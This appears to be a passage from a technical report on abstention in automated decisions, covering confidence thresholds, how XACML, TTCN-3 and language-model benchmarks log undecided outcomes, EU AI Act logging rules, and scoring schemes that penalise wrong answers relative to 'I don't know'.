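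However, recalibration usually doesn't change the order of the cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. System A got 900 of its 1,000 claims right, so with an ideal ranking B could have answered 800 without a mistake, but it made 30. If the insurer recalibrates B without changing the order and still wants 80% coverage, B will answer the same 800 claims and make the same 30 mistakes.

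No threshold deals well with those errors if B gives them very high confidence scores. A wrong payment at 98% confidence gets past every threshold below 0.98, and a higher threshold would probably withhold most of the right answers as well. Extra training can help a little. After training on 323 difficult examples, the high-confidence error rate of Chandrasekaran's model fell from 5.6% to 4.9% at a threshold of 0.85.

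Improving the ranking requires new information. In tests on photographs in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that a standard recalibration method improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap to the ideal. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most, because cases on which the networks disagreed moved down the ranking.

### When the data changes

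A threshold can also go out of date. Suppose the insurer sets one using claims on houses and then starts to insure boats. The confidence scores may look the same but mean something different.

Saeed and colleagues measured this with two open language models, Qwen3-0.6B and the larger Qwen3-4B, which chose answers from fixed lists. They set thresholds for a 10% error rate using tasks such as sorting news stories and answering science questions. Then they changed the subject, the mix of right answers or the list of options. Nine changed datasets and three training runs gave 27 tests for each model.

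| Rule | Tests above the 10% target (smaller / larger model) | Average error rate on answered cases | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest probability | 15 / 5 | 16.0% / 7.7% | 43.4% / 55.5% |
| Conformal sets, answering only with one label | 14 / 9 | 24.5% / 12.1% | 53.6% / 73.8% |
| Threshold on a learned risk score | 5 / 3 | 6.4% / 4.8% | 37.9% / 55.8% |

The conformal result partly reflects a mismatch of goals, since conformal sets don't guarantee a 10% error rate on answered cases. The learned score did best. It combines the highest probability with other signals, including the number of options and the top answer's lead over the next. The number of options probably matters because a probability of 0.6 means something different in a list of two than in a list of 77.

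Some changes made every rule fail. On bank customers' messages with 77 possible topics and financial news posts with 20, the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so that any answer would be wrong, their full system still answered about 60% of the questions.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that no guarantee can hold against arbitrary changes in the data unless it assumes something about their structure or allows the system to abstain on some cases. Monitoring can catch some changes. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in each batch of 50 cases with the usual mix, and detected 95% to 99% of the changes in how common each right answer was, which confidence-based detectors had missed. An insurer could run the same check on its ratio of payments to denials without waiting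 to learn which decisions were right.

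## How the outcome is written into the record

This kind of monitoring relies on the log. If the log stores abstentions as denials, a broken server can look like a run of bad claims. Designers of access controls, equipment tests and language-model benchmarks have all had to choose how to store an undecided case, and each of their formats loses information the insurer would want to keep.

### Four decisions in XACML

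XACML is a language for writing access rules, such as who may open a customer's file. The standards body OASIS published version 3.0 in 2013. A decision engine evaluates the rules, while a separate enforcing program guards the file and acts on the engine's decision. The engine returns one of four values:

- Permit, if the person may have access
- Deny, if the person may not
- NotApplicable, if the engine has no policy that applies to the request
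- Indeterminate, if the engine is unable to evaluate the request.

NotApplicable and Indeterminate need different fixes. If the insurer has no rule about drone footage, the result is NotApplicable and someone has to write a rule. The result is Indeterminate when a rule depends on the handler's department but the request doesn't include it, so someone has to supply the department.

OASIS's examples of problems that produce an Indeterminate result include missing attributes (facts about the person, the file or the circumstances), network errors and division by zero. Because missing data and technical faults share one value, a status code has to distinguish them, and it effectively serves as a reason code. The code "missing-attribute" means that the engine needs more information, "syntax-error" that a policy or request is malformed, and "processing-error" that something went wrong during the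 evaluation.

With the status code "missing-attribute", the engine can also list the attributes it lacks, so that the enforcing program can fetch their values and resubmit the request. To avoid an endless loop, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that generalises XACML 3.0, prohibits the engine from listing an attribute that the request already supplied. Repeated requests therefore eventually produce Permit, Deny or an Indeterminate with a different code.

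An operator can't count on getting the reason, though. The status field is optional in ACAL, and an engine may withhold the list of missing attributes for security, presumably because an intruder could learn from it which attributes to forge.

A missing attribute produces an Indeterminate only if the rule marks that attribute as required. Otherwise the engine treats the missing value as an empty collection, and a match against an empty collection is false. Suppose a rule denies access to handlers who are related to the customer. If the rule doesn't mark the relationship as required and the request leaves it out, the rule does not apply, and another rule can grant access. The log then contains an ordinary Permit, with no sign that the engine skipped a check.

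### One combination, step by step

Now suppose that the author did mark the relationship as required. A handler asks to open a customer's file, and the insurer has two rules:

- permit access if the handler works in claims
- deny access if the handler is related to the customer.

The first rule gives Permit because the handler works in claims. The engine cannot evaluate the second because the request contains nothing about relationships, so it labels the result with the answers the rule could have given. Indeterminate{D} means the rule could have produced Deny but not Permit, Indeterminate{P} means the reverse, and Indeterminate{DP} means either was possible. The second rule can only deny or not apply, so its result is Indeterminate{D}.

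The engine then has to combine the two results. Under the method called "deny-overrides", which gives denials priority, it takes the first line that fits from a list that OASIS sets out in a 2024 draft of XACML 4.0:

1. If any result is Deny, return Deny.
2. If any is Indeterminate{DP}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
3. If any is Indeterminate{D} and another is Permit or Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{DP}.
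4. If any is Indeterminate{D}, return Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any is Permit, return Permit.
6. If any is Indeterminate{P}, return Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, return NotApplicable.

The third line applies, so the combined result is Indeterminate{DP}. That makes sense because the answer depends on a missing fact, and would be Deny if the handler is related to the customer and Permit if not.

OASIS then requires the engine to drop the label from any labelled result at the top level and return a plain Indeterminate. When a developer asked about this on the XACML mailing list in 2012, Rich replied in *Some Doubts On Indeterminate Result With 3.0* that the labels are only for the engine's internal processing. The 2026 ACAL draft keeps the rule.

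The table shows what the enforcing program receives if the facts about the handler change.

| "Works in claims" rule | "Related to customer" rule | Combined result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate |
| NotApplicable | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate |
| Indeterminate{P} | NotApplicable | Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate |
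| Indeterminate{P} | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Finding out whether the handler is related to the customer is well worth doing in the top row but pointless in the second, because that handler doesn't work in claims and no rule could grant access. The engine returns a plain Indeterminate in both cases, and if it also lists the missing attribute, it lists the relationship both times. An insurer that wants to tell these cases apart has to log the label inside the engine, before the response is sent.

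A missing fact is a reason to abstain only if it could change the answer. In the bottom row, the engine has no data on whether the handler works in claims, but the handler is recorded as related to the customer, so the answer is Deny either way.

### When Indeterminate becomes a denial

When the result is Indeterminate, the enforcing program must still either open the file or keep it shut. OASIS does not define what a basic enforcing program does in this case, but it also describes two types with a fixed response. A deny-biased program denies access unless the result is Permit, and a permit-biased program grants access unless the result is Deny. Both may also take other steps, such as consulting another engine or sending a fuller request.

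For customers' files, denying access is usually the safer choice. Denial does less damage if the log records the engine's decision as well as the program's action. If the log records only the action, the handler's entry is "denied", just as the customer's brother's would be. A manager who uses the log to count conflicts of interest could then mistake a fault in the staff register for a sudden rise in conflicts.

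An XACML policy can attach obligations to a decision. These are instructions that the enforcing program must carry out, such as emailing a manager about every denial. Under OASIS's rules, the engine returns no obligations with an Indeterminate, so a deny-biased program would refuse the handler access without sending the email.

Another combining method, "deny-unless-permit", removes the abstention inside the engine. It returns Permit if any result is Permit, and Deny otherwise. OASIS recommends it at the top level of a set of policies, where it guarantees a definite answer. In the example, placing it above the deny-overrides policy converts Indeterminate{DP} to Deny, so even a log of the engine's responses doesn't show that a fact was missing.

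If the author instead applies deny-unless-permit directly to the two rules, the handler gets in, because the first rule's Permit is enough and the engine disregards the rule it could not evaluate. The same request can therefore appear in the log as Indeterminate, Deny or Permit, depending on how the author combined the rules.

NotApplicable has a similar problem. In the ACAL draft, OASIS warns that many web servers treat it as equivalent to Permit. A web address can have several equivalent spellings, so a request for a protected page might use one that matches no rule, and the server would grant access. The draft recommends adding a policy that denies whatever the other policies don't cover. This is sensible security, but the log will show "denied" for requests that no other policy covered.

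### Verdicts that can only get worse

*The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (2021), from the European standards body ETSI, defines TTCN-3, a language for testing communications equipment. A test has one of five verdicts: none, pass, inconclusive, fail or error. A tester uses "inconclusive" when the result supports neither a pass nor a fail, for example when the network drops a call before the phone under test can respond. "Error" is reserved for faults in the test system, and only that system can set it. TTCN-3 therefore separates inconclusive results from system faults, while XACML records both as Indeterminate.

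Whoever writes a test has to decide what verdict a timeout should produce. ETSI's *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, a library of shared test code, sets the verdict to inconclusive after a timeout, to fail after an error and to pass otherwise. Its functions return a code for what happened, and a separate function converts that code into a verdict at the end, so a tester who wants to treat timeouts differently only has to change that function.

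During a run, a new verdict replaces the old one only if it is worse, in the order none, pass, inconclusive, fail, error. Suppose a phone test has four steps:

| Step | Result of the step | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Place a call | Pass | Pass |
| Transfer the call | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Hang up | Pass | Inconclusive |
| Send a text message | Fail | Fail |

This rule stops a later success from hiding a step that established nothing. But the final verdict of "fail" hides the inconclusive transfer, so counting only final verdicts underestimates how often steps are inconclusive. Deny-overrides has the same effect, because a single Deny hides every rule that the engine could not evaluate.

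An insurance claim usually moves in the opposite direction. The hail claim starts as "cannot conclude" and ends as a payment or a denial once somebody obtains a photograph. If log entries could only get worse, the log could not show that anyone had resolved the claim. If the resolution overwrote the first outcome, the log would lose the abstention and System B would appear to have decided the claim. The insurer therefore needs one field for what the system returned and another for how the case ended.

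### A separate score that becomes a zero

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing language models, can score a response as correct (C), incorrect (I), partially correct (P) or no answer (N). To calculate an average, it converts these letters to numbers, by default 1 for C, 0.5 for P and 0 for both I and N.

At that point, a wrong answer can no longer be told apart from no answer. If System B's 1,000 claims were an Inspect test, it would score 0.77, the same as a system with 770 right answers and 230 wrong ones. The log still has the letter for each question, so a researcher can count the letters or replace the default conversion, but someone who reads only the headline figure can't.

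The Inspect version of *AbstentionBench* stores two true-or-false values for each question. The field "target" is true if the model should abstain, and "score" is true if the grader judged that it did. Together, they distinguish justified abstentions from unjustified ones and identify the questions that the model answered when it should have abstained.

The field names are easy to misread, because "score: true" looks like a success but is the wrong result whenever "target" is false. The two fields also don't show whether an answer was correct, so they are not enough to calculate selective risk. A model that answered every answerable question wrongly would look perfect as long as it abstained on all the others.

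### A record for the hail claim

An insurer can combine the useful parts of these formats in one record. In the example below, a reviewer asked for a close-up photograph, which showed that the dents came from a collision. The right-hand column gives a calculation that each field allows.

| Field | Entry | What the insurer can calculate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 20817, dents to a car | Coverage per claim, even if the system runs some claims more than once |
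| Outcome | Cannot conclude | Coverage, and selective risk once reviewers have checked some answered claims |
| Best candidate answer | Pay | How many errors the abstentions prevented, and how many right answers they withheld |
| Confidence | 0.62 | Calibration, including on claims below the threshold |
| Threshold in force | 0.90 | What a different threshold would have changed |
| Reason code | Below threshold; reviewer added "conflicting reports" | How many abstentions each remedy could resolve |
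| Model and policy version | Claims model 3.2; motor policy rules 14 | Coverage and error rate before and after an update |
| Where the case went | Motor assessors | Workload and cost for each team |
| Final resolution | Denied: collision damage | Error rate of the whole process, if someone rechecks a sample |
| Times | Abstained 3 June, 09:14; opened 5 June, 10:05; resolved 9 June, 15:10 | Time in the queue and time to a decision |

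Recording the best candidate answer is useful because an abstention otherwise leaves no evidence of what the system would have answered. Here the candidate was "pay" and the right answer was "deny", so the abstention prevented an error. The same comparison across B's 200 abstentions would show that it avoided 70 errors and withheld 130 right answers. A system that rejects a claim before the predictor runs should record "not computed", because a blank could also mean that the software failed to save the answer.

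The insurer can use the recorded confidence and threshold to check what B would have done at a different threshold. At 0.6, B would have wrongly paid this claim. Repeating the check for every resolved claim shows how many errors and right answers each lower threshold would have added. The log should store the threshold with each record, since the insurer may change it. If coverage rises in July, the insurer needs to know whether the claims got easier or someone lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8.

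The reason code needs care because B could report only low confidence, and a reviewer had to discover that the two reports disagreed. XACML is a good model for storing both reasons, because its status codes can nest, with minor codes that qualify a major one. The software could write "below threshold" as the major code, and the reviewer could add "conflicting reports" beneath it. If the software guessed at the cause instead, the insurer might ask customers for documents they had already sent.

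The recorded version should cover the rules and settings as well as the model. XACML partly supports this with an optional feature that returns a list of the policies that applied to a request. But OASIS allows the list to include other policies in force, so it may not show which ones determined the result.

A rerun of *AbstentionBench* shows why the settings matter. On one set of mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 51% of those it should have left unanswered, compared with 65% in the original paper. The people who ran it published the exact command, which used the paper's settings but sampled at most 100 questions from each dataset, few enough that chance could plausibly explain the gap. Without the command, a reader might reasonably have suspected a change in the model.

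The insurer also needs to record the claims that B answered, because it can't calculate coverage without the total number of claims. Reviewers see only the deferred claims by default, so the insurer must also have them check a sample of B's answers to estimate selective risk. The reviewers can be wrong too. "Final resolution" records how the insurer closed the claim, which may differ from the correct answer.

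### Blanks, denials and errors

Suppose the insurer has no value for "cannot conclude" and has to record B's 200 abstentions some other way. Assume that B paid 640 of the 800 claims it answered and denied the other 160.

If the insurer stores the abstentions as blanks, many analysis programs will skip them. The report will show an accuracy of 96.25% on 800 claims, with nothing to indicate that there were 1,000. It will also be impossible to tell the abstentions apart from claims lost in a crash.

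Storing the abstentions as denials raises the number of denials from 160 to 360, and the denial rate from 20% of answered claims to 36% of all claims, although B itself has not changed. If the insurer later trains a new model on the log, the model will learn to deny claims with conflicting reports. An analyst can still find most of the false denials if the log contains each claim's confidence and threshold, by looking for claims that fell below the threshold. But if the log contains only the word "deny", the analyst cannot tell them from other denials, and the damage may be permanent.

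If the log records System B's abstentions as errors, B appears to have made 230 mistakes instead of 30, and the insurer might replace it with System A, which made 100. "Error" can also mean a software fault, so a team could spend a long time looking for a bug in a system that is working as designed.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation in use.

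The article does not mention abstentions, confidence or thresholds. A sudden rise in "cannot conclude" outcomes is probably relevant to monitoring, and a provider that logged none of them would struggle to defend that choice. But the article does not prescribe a format, so it does not clearly rule out storing an abstention as a denial.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't require them to keep the input data from a search that found no match. An investigator could therefore struggle to tell later whether the person was missing from the database or the picture was too blurred to use.

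Other articles require the companies that provide and use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A disputed claim can easily take longer than that to resolve. If a company deletes the first entry on schedule, it won't be able to link the final resolution to it.

These rules may not apply to the hypothetical insurer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims for hail damage or burst pipes.

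The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

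## Scoring an abstention against a wrong answer

Even when a log records "cannot conclude" as a separate value, someone has to decide how many points it is worth. That decision affects both how systems rank and which versions developers keep, since they tend to keep the ones that score well.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

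Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for someone's birthday and has no information about it. If it guesses 10 September, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guessed would score about 10 points and give about 3,640 wrong answers. It would rank above a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature, prove the general version:

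1. The grader gives 1 point to at least one possible answer and 0 to every abstention.
2. The system may not know which answer that is, but the list of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has some chance of being right.
3. That answer has a higher expected score than any abstention.

The proof holds whatever probabilities the system assigns to the possible answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model maximizes its expected accuracy by guessing rather than abstaining.

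How much a model gains by guessing depends on the format. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* examines four well-known benchmarks and finds that none gives credit for abstaining. Two are multiple choice, where a random pick among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. The other two require the model to write a program or work out a number, and a random attempt earns almost nothing. But a wrong answer still scores no lower than an abstention, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to teach the model to abstain.

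On this measure, the insurer's System A scores 900 points and System B scores 770. If B is A with a rejector added, deleting the rejector would raise B's accuracy by 13 percentage points, and the 70 extra wrong decisions would not lower its score.

### What an error penalty does

The usual remedy is an *error penalty*, L. A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer now scores −L.

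Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, so it is better than abstaining when p > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L).

This is Chow's rule with costs measured in points lost relative to a right answer. An abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L, so the earlier costs of 1 for an abstention and 10 for a wrong answer correspond to L = 9.

| Penalty L | Answer only above | System A's score | System B's score |
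|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 900 | 770 |
| 1 | 50% | 800 | 740 |
| 3 | 75% | 600 | 680 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 500 |
| 16 | 94.1% | −700 | 290 |
| 100 | 99% | −9,100 | −2,230 |

A system that abstained on every claim would score 0 at every penalty. It would tie with A at L = 9 and beat both systems at L = 100.

B overtakes A between L = 1 and L = 3. Their scores are equal when 900 − 100L = 770 − 30L, which makes L about 1.86 and the threshold 65%. A was also 65% accurate on the 200 claims that B withheld, getting 130 right. The two figures have to match if both systems use the same predictor, because at that penalty a batch answered with 65% accuracy scores zero on average, the same as a batch the insurer withholds.

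B's threshold of 0.9 suits L = 9. At L = 1.86, B would do better if it also answered the withheld claims on which its confidence is above 0.65, provided that its confidence is well calibrated.

Penalizing wrong answers can rank systems the same way as giving credit for abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, where t = L/(1 + L). Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns these into 1, −L and 0. This conversion is the same for every case, so it doesn't change which system is ahead. With L = 3, for example, B leads A by 680 to 600 under the penalty, and by 920 to 900 with a credit of 0.75 for each abstention.

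A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In a SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. If a right answer earns one point, o4-mini leads only when a wrong answer loses less than about 0.08 points.

### Fifteen years of SV-COMP

Researchers who build software verifiers have scored "unknown" separately for years. A verifier is a program that checks whether another program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. It returns "true" if the property holds and "false" if it finds a violation. In SV-COMP, an annual contest for verifiers, it can also return "unknown". According to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* for 2024, that outcome covers crashes, time-outs and running out of memory, as well as problems the verifier cannot decide.

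*Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) lists 0 points for "unknown". *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), the report on the 2026 contest, lists only the results that earn or lose points, and these have not changed since 2021.

| Verifier's answer | If right | If wrong | Answering pays when | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (the property holds) | +2 | −32 | 2p > 32(1 − p) | 32/34, or 94.1% |
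| False (violation found) | +1 | −16 | p > 16(1 − p) | 16/17, or 94.1% |

A wrong "true" certifies a faulty program and carries twice the penalty of a false alarm. A right "true" also earns twice as many points as a right "false", so the confidence threshold is the same for both verdicts. The doubling makes proofs count for more in the final score. To require more confidence for a proof, the organisers would have to raise the penalty without raising the reward. For example, scoring +1 for a right "true" and −32 for a wrong one would imply a threshold of 97%.

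In many categories, a verifier earns points for a right answer only if it also supplies a "witness", a file of evidence for the answer, and a separate tool confirms the witness. A right answer with an unconfirmed witness earns 0, just like "unknown". This raises the break-even probability slightly, from 94.1% to 94.4% if the checking tools confirm 95% of the witnesses for right answers.

The 2026 contest had 36,402 tasks on C programs, each limited to 15 minutes of processor time. The overall winner, UAutomizer, earned points on 16,550 of them, fewer than half. It gave another 736 right answers without a confirmed witness, and 10 wrong ones. About 0.06% of its answers were therefore wrong, far below the 6% chance of error that the threshold would allow for a single answer. Verifiers usually answer because they have found a proof or a violation, so most of their errors probably come from faults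 in the tool rather than from guesses that narrowly passed a threshold.

The second-placed tool, CPAchecker, earned points on 21,632 tasks and made only 4 errors. It came second because the organisers average the score per task across categories, so a small category counts as much as a large one, and UAutomizer did better in several of the smaller ones. This weighting does not change the 94% threshold, because it multiplies the rewards and penalties within a category by the same amount.

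Penalties probably decided second place among verifiers for concurrent programs (programs that do several things at once). The new tool iekke earned points on 2,473 tasks and Dartagnan on 2,052. But iekke also raised 44 false alarms and produced 22 wrong proofs, and lost 1,408 points for them before weighting. Dartagnan made four errors and lost 80. Dartagnan finished second with 3,516 points, ahead of iekke with 3,428.

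Four of the 11 verifiers for Java programs scored below zero, the lowest at −13,809. A program that answered "unknown" 1,731 times would have scored higher than all four. Three of the four no longer have a team supporting them in the contest.

The main rankings of SMT-COMP, the equivalent contest for logic solvers, are harsher on wrong answers. "Unknown" counts as neither correct nor an error, and a solver with fewer errors ranks above one with more, however many problems each has solved. One wrong answer therefore puts a solver below a rival that returned "unknown" to everything. A penalty of L per wrong answer would guarantee the same ranking only if L were about as large as the number of problems. With 1,000 problems, that means a threshold of 99.9%.

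### Choosing the penalty

Any single penalty looks arbitrary, because the harm from a mistake depends on how someone uses the answer. SV-COMP, for example, applies the same 94% to a short test program and to code from a Linux device driver. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

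But accuracy also uses a fixed penalty of zero, and few people would defend zero for lifts. Converting a penalty into a threshold also makes it easier to argue about, because someone who disagrees can say what the percentage should be. SMT-COMP's organisers do this for an additional ranking of the best solver overall. In each group of problems, a solver that makes no errors can earn up to 1 point, and a solver that makes any error loses 2, before an adjustment for the size of the group. The organisers explain that entering a possibly faulty solver that can solve everything is worthwhile if the chance of an error is below 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. They chose 2 to reward reliability without discouraging people from entering new solvers.

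A tester can also avoid choosing one penalty by averaging over all of them. Suppose a system states its confidence c in an answer, and answers whenever c is above the credit t for abstaining. Let k be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For every t below c, the system answers and earns k. For every t above c, it abstains and earns t. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives

ck + (1 − c²)/2

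Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives k − (k − c)², the reward in the method that Arora and colleagues compared with their own. This reward is therefore a rescaled average over every possible penalty for abstaining, although its formula has no term for abstention. A system maximises its expected score by stating its true probability of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, mentions the general result that every scoring rule which rewards honest probabilities in this way is a mixture of threshold scores.

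Averaging across thresholds still involves a choice, because it gives a threshold of 10% the same weight as one of 99%. A lift manufacturer would want nearly all the weight on the highest thresholds. Reporting scores at several penalties is less elegant, but it lets readers use the score for the penalty that fits their case.

### A survey of language-model benchmarks

To find out how common accuracy scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards. The benchmarks include GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten give essentially no credit for "I don't know".

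The exception is WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even WildBench may score a wrong answer above an abstention. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and that could easily describe "I don't know". A "fair" reply with factual errors or hallucinations (confident falsehoods) can get 5 or 6.

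The survey dates from June 2025 and covers general leaderboards, so it leaves out specialised tests such as AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that specialised tests can't solve the problem while the most prominent scores still reward guessing. A developer who makes a model more cautious would score higher on one specialised test and lower on most other tests.

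This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence of how much it affects developers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though, without special instructions, it gets fewer SimpleQA questions right than o4-mini, so companies evidently care about some things besides accuracy.

### Telling the model the score

Kalai and colleagues propose giving language models an *open rubric*, a question that states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. A prompt might explain that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so the model should abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess. In a closed rubric, the grader may apply the same penalty, but the prompt doesn't mention it.

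They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is a consistency check:

1. The model answers the same question twice, independently.
2. The same model then judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first one. Otherwise it abstains.

The researchers ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question for the two lowest penalties, first without the check and then with it.

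| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

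The check lowered the ordinary accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the check. With an open rubric and a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The closed-rubric scores also show how many errors the check prevented. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5 must therefore have answered about 44% of the questions wrongly without the check (0.49 − 0.05) and about 14% with it (0.42 − 0.28). It gave up 7 right answers per hundred questions to avoid 30 wrong ones. System B's ratio was much worse, since it gave up 130 right answers to avoid 70 wrong ones.

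Two details weaken the case for the open rubric. With a penalty of 1, the check helped every model under the closed rubric too, and it helped GPT-5 more there (by 0.23) than under the open one (by 0.12). The penalty therefore made the check worthwhile even when the prompt didn't mention it. With an open rubric and no penalty, the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. The small gains in that column therefore didn't come from abstaining, which cannot raise accuracy.

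The open rubric also stops a test from penalising a model for misjudging what the tester wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 when the prompt gave no scoring rule and 0.46 when it asked for a best guess. GPT-5-mini rose from 16.0% to 21.8% with the same change, overtaking o4-mini, which got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate under the closed rubric because it was cautious, not because it knew less.

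At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they abstained more often as the penalty rose. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored zero, which is higher than any of the four models scored at these penalties.

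One objection to stating the scoring rule in the prompt is that people rarely do this when they ask questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics, which leave the rule unstated, are closer to ordinary use. Closed rubrics could also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be, although graders would then have to put a number on each kind of harm. GPT-5's results suggest that stating the rule matters. At a penalty of 1 and without the check, it scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule but only 0.05 when the prompt left it out, as a customer's question usually would.

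The objection is weaker for companies. An insurer can write the threshold into its chatbot's standing instructions once, so its customers never have to mention it. For that use, a test with a stated threshold is realistic. But developers learn little from it about a chatbot whose operator states no threshold, so they need to test with and without one.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

An insurer that writes a threshold into its instructions is also relying on the model to apply it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked models for their confidence and stated penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers in the prompts. A penalty of 100 implies a confidence threshold of 99%, so the models should have abstained on almost every question in Humanity's Last Exam, but they still answered almost all of them. Adding an instruction to use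 their confidence when deciding whether to answer made practically no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). Averaged over penalties (L) of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score on the exam from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models' stated confidence contains useful information. But all ten still scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The models' inflated confidence limited how much the thresholds could help. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

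Kalai and colleagues' models did respond to higher penalties to some extent. The difference could come from the questions or the wording of the prompts. *Honesty over Accuracy (2025)*, for example, told models that a wrong answer would lose 100 points and asked them to maximise the expected reward, so they had to work out the threshold themselves. Kalai and colleagues' prompts stated the threshold.

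Moon's experiments separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the threshold. He used the rule from the Nature paper on 12 versions of small open models. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Without the line, the same change in threshold lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

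A model might fail this test because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To check for that, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, told them how likely it was to be correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. Misjudging their own chance of being right therefore doesn't fully explain why these models fail, though larger ones may do better.

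A high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model is following the stated penalty. A tester can check by asking the same questions at several confidence thresholds. If a model abstains on a question at 50%, it should also abstain at 90%.

Applying the threshold outside the model guarantees this kind of consistency, but the confidence scores still have to suit the questions. Moon calibrated such a system on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a 75% threshold, the system scored worse than simply adding the "I abstain" line.

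### Hedged answers

All these schemes sort replies into right, wrong and abstained, which is awkward for a hedge such as "I would guess 1987, but I'm not sure". If it counts as an answer and 1987 is wrong, the chatbot loses as many points as it would for stating the date as fact. Kalai and colleagues say they chose three outcomes for simplicity and that extending the tests to hedged language would be desirable.

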